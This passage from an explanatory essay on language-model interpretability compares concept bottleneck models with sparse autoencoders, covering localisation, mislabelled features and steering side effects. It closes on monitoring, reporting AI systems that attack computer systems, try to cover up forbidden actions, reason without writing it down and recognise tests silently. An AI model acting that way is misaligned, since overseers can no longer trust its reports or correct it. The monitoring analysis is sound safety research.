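The corresponding figure for Steerling's design is the drop in HellaSwag score mentioned earlier, from about 0.36 to 0.31 without the residual. Guessing among the four endings would score 0.25, so removing the residual loses nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that larger versions route more of their predictions through concepts and less through the residual. It also reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B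 achieved this with the residual included, so the result shows that the design is competitive but not that the concepts alone are enough.

Some researchers doubt that a second network is needed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can understand most of a network's neurons directly, and that the field misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites a result from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. On the curve assumed above, a rise from 2.0 to 2.06 would still be equivalent to cutting the model's training compute to about a third. The result does suggest that an explanation can focus on a small share of the neurons, though each of those neurons still needs an accurate description.

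The unexplained share can also grow as an explanation gets longer. In circuit tracing, researchers follow a model's computation on one prompt from feature to feature, using error terms to stand for the parts that the features miss. If 10% of the influence passes through error terms at each step, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, passes through named features at all ten steps of a ten-step path. A trace may therefore explain most of each step while most of the influence from prompt to answer still passes through at least one error term. A user who only wants to know whether one feature mattered at one point needs much less of the path explained.

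Even a complete set of features would not solve every problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that a model passes its features through a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. As a result, two features that are never active together can have a strong connection in the model's weights. Someone who treated the connections as reasons for a prediction would include some that never take effect.

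### Where the comparison with localisation fails

Interpretability researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Espinosa Zarlenga regards localisation as a formal version of monosemanticity. Localisation requires a concept's component to add what the true concept would add. Turning a monosemantic feature up or down to change a model's output would then be a form of benign leakage. On this view, researchers who build concept models should follow interpretability researchers in accepting that models contain unnamed information and trying to keep each concept separate from it.

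This helps show what the two fields share, but monosemanticity does not guarantee localisation. The copying model fails localisation even though its chest score is perfectly monosemantic, responding only to striped chests. An SAE feature could fail in the same way if the error term, or a group of other features, already contained its information.

The more serious difference is when the concepts are named. In a CBM, people define a concept such as "striped chest" first, so the model's score for it can be right or wrong. The localisation condition depends on that definition because it compares the score with the concept's true value. An SAE finds a feature first and somebody names it afterwards, so there is no true value until the name is fixed, and the name itself may be wrong.

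Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages. The person naming it reads the 100 where it is strongest, finds that they are all contracts, and calls it "legal language". If only 300 of the 1,000 are legal texts and the rest are recipes and manuals with numbered steps, the name is wrong for 70% of the passages, even though it fits all 100 that the person read. An explanation that cites "legal language" for a recipe would be false, and someone who turns the feature down to make a reply less formal might remove the reply's numbering.

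Concepts chosen in advance can have a milder form of this problem. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from their review classifier, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about something being overpriced in 79% of those reviews. It may have missed the complaint in some of the other 21%, but the unit for "overpriced" probably also responded to other complaints. About three quarters of Steerling's concepts are discovered rather than chosen in advance, so they can only be named afterwards.

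There may also be no single correct set of features to name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites findings that SAEs trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random SAEs match trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has a commercial reason to stress SAEs' weaknesses, but the same problem appeared with random concepts in image models.

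Even a direction computed for a known concept may also affect other concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes experiments that steered two language models with directions for mathematical concepts. In the larger model, steering on neutral prompts moved the concept the intended way in 48 of 53 cases. But on texts about a narrower concept, adding the direction for the broader one affected many other concepts more than the broader concept itself, whose median rank by size of effect was between 17th and 48th of 136. Steering strongly in the opposite direction raised the readings of all the concepts, including the one it should have lowered. Anyone who wants to claim that a direction acts on only one concept needs to measure these side effects.

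### From full explanations to monitoring

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were making progress.

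Lindsey also gives reasons based on the models themselves. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to a particular incident, which doesn't require explaining the whole model.

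Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the language model under study. One copy describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

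This tool needs no concept list, but its descriptions are still partial and can leak information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The two copies could in principle come to use "big" for one kind of activity and "large" for another, just as scores of 0.9 and 0.7 for "striped chest" recorded the colour of the eyebrow. This would improve the reconstruction, but a human reader would miss the difference. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

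A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that indicate which concepts a model represents at a given layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it removes spurious words and sources of noise.

Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A partial account can still be useful without being that reliable. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies conceal a harmful aim, and a monitor flags 60 of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 1,059 alerts, 60 of them real. An investigator who checked them all would find most of the harmful replies after reading about 1% of the total. But the monitor would miss the other 40 harmful replies, so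 a description that mentions nothing harmful can't show that a reply is safe.
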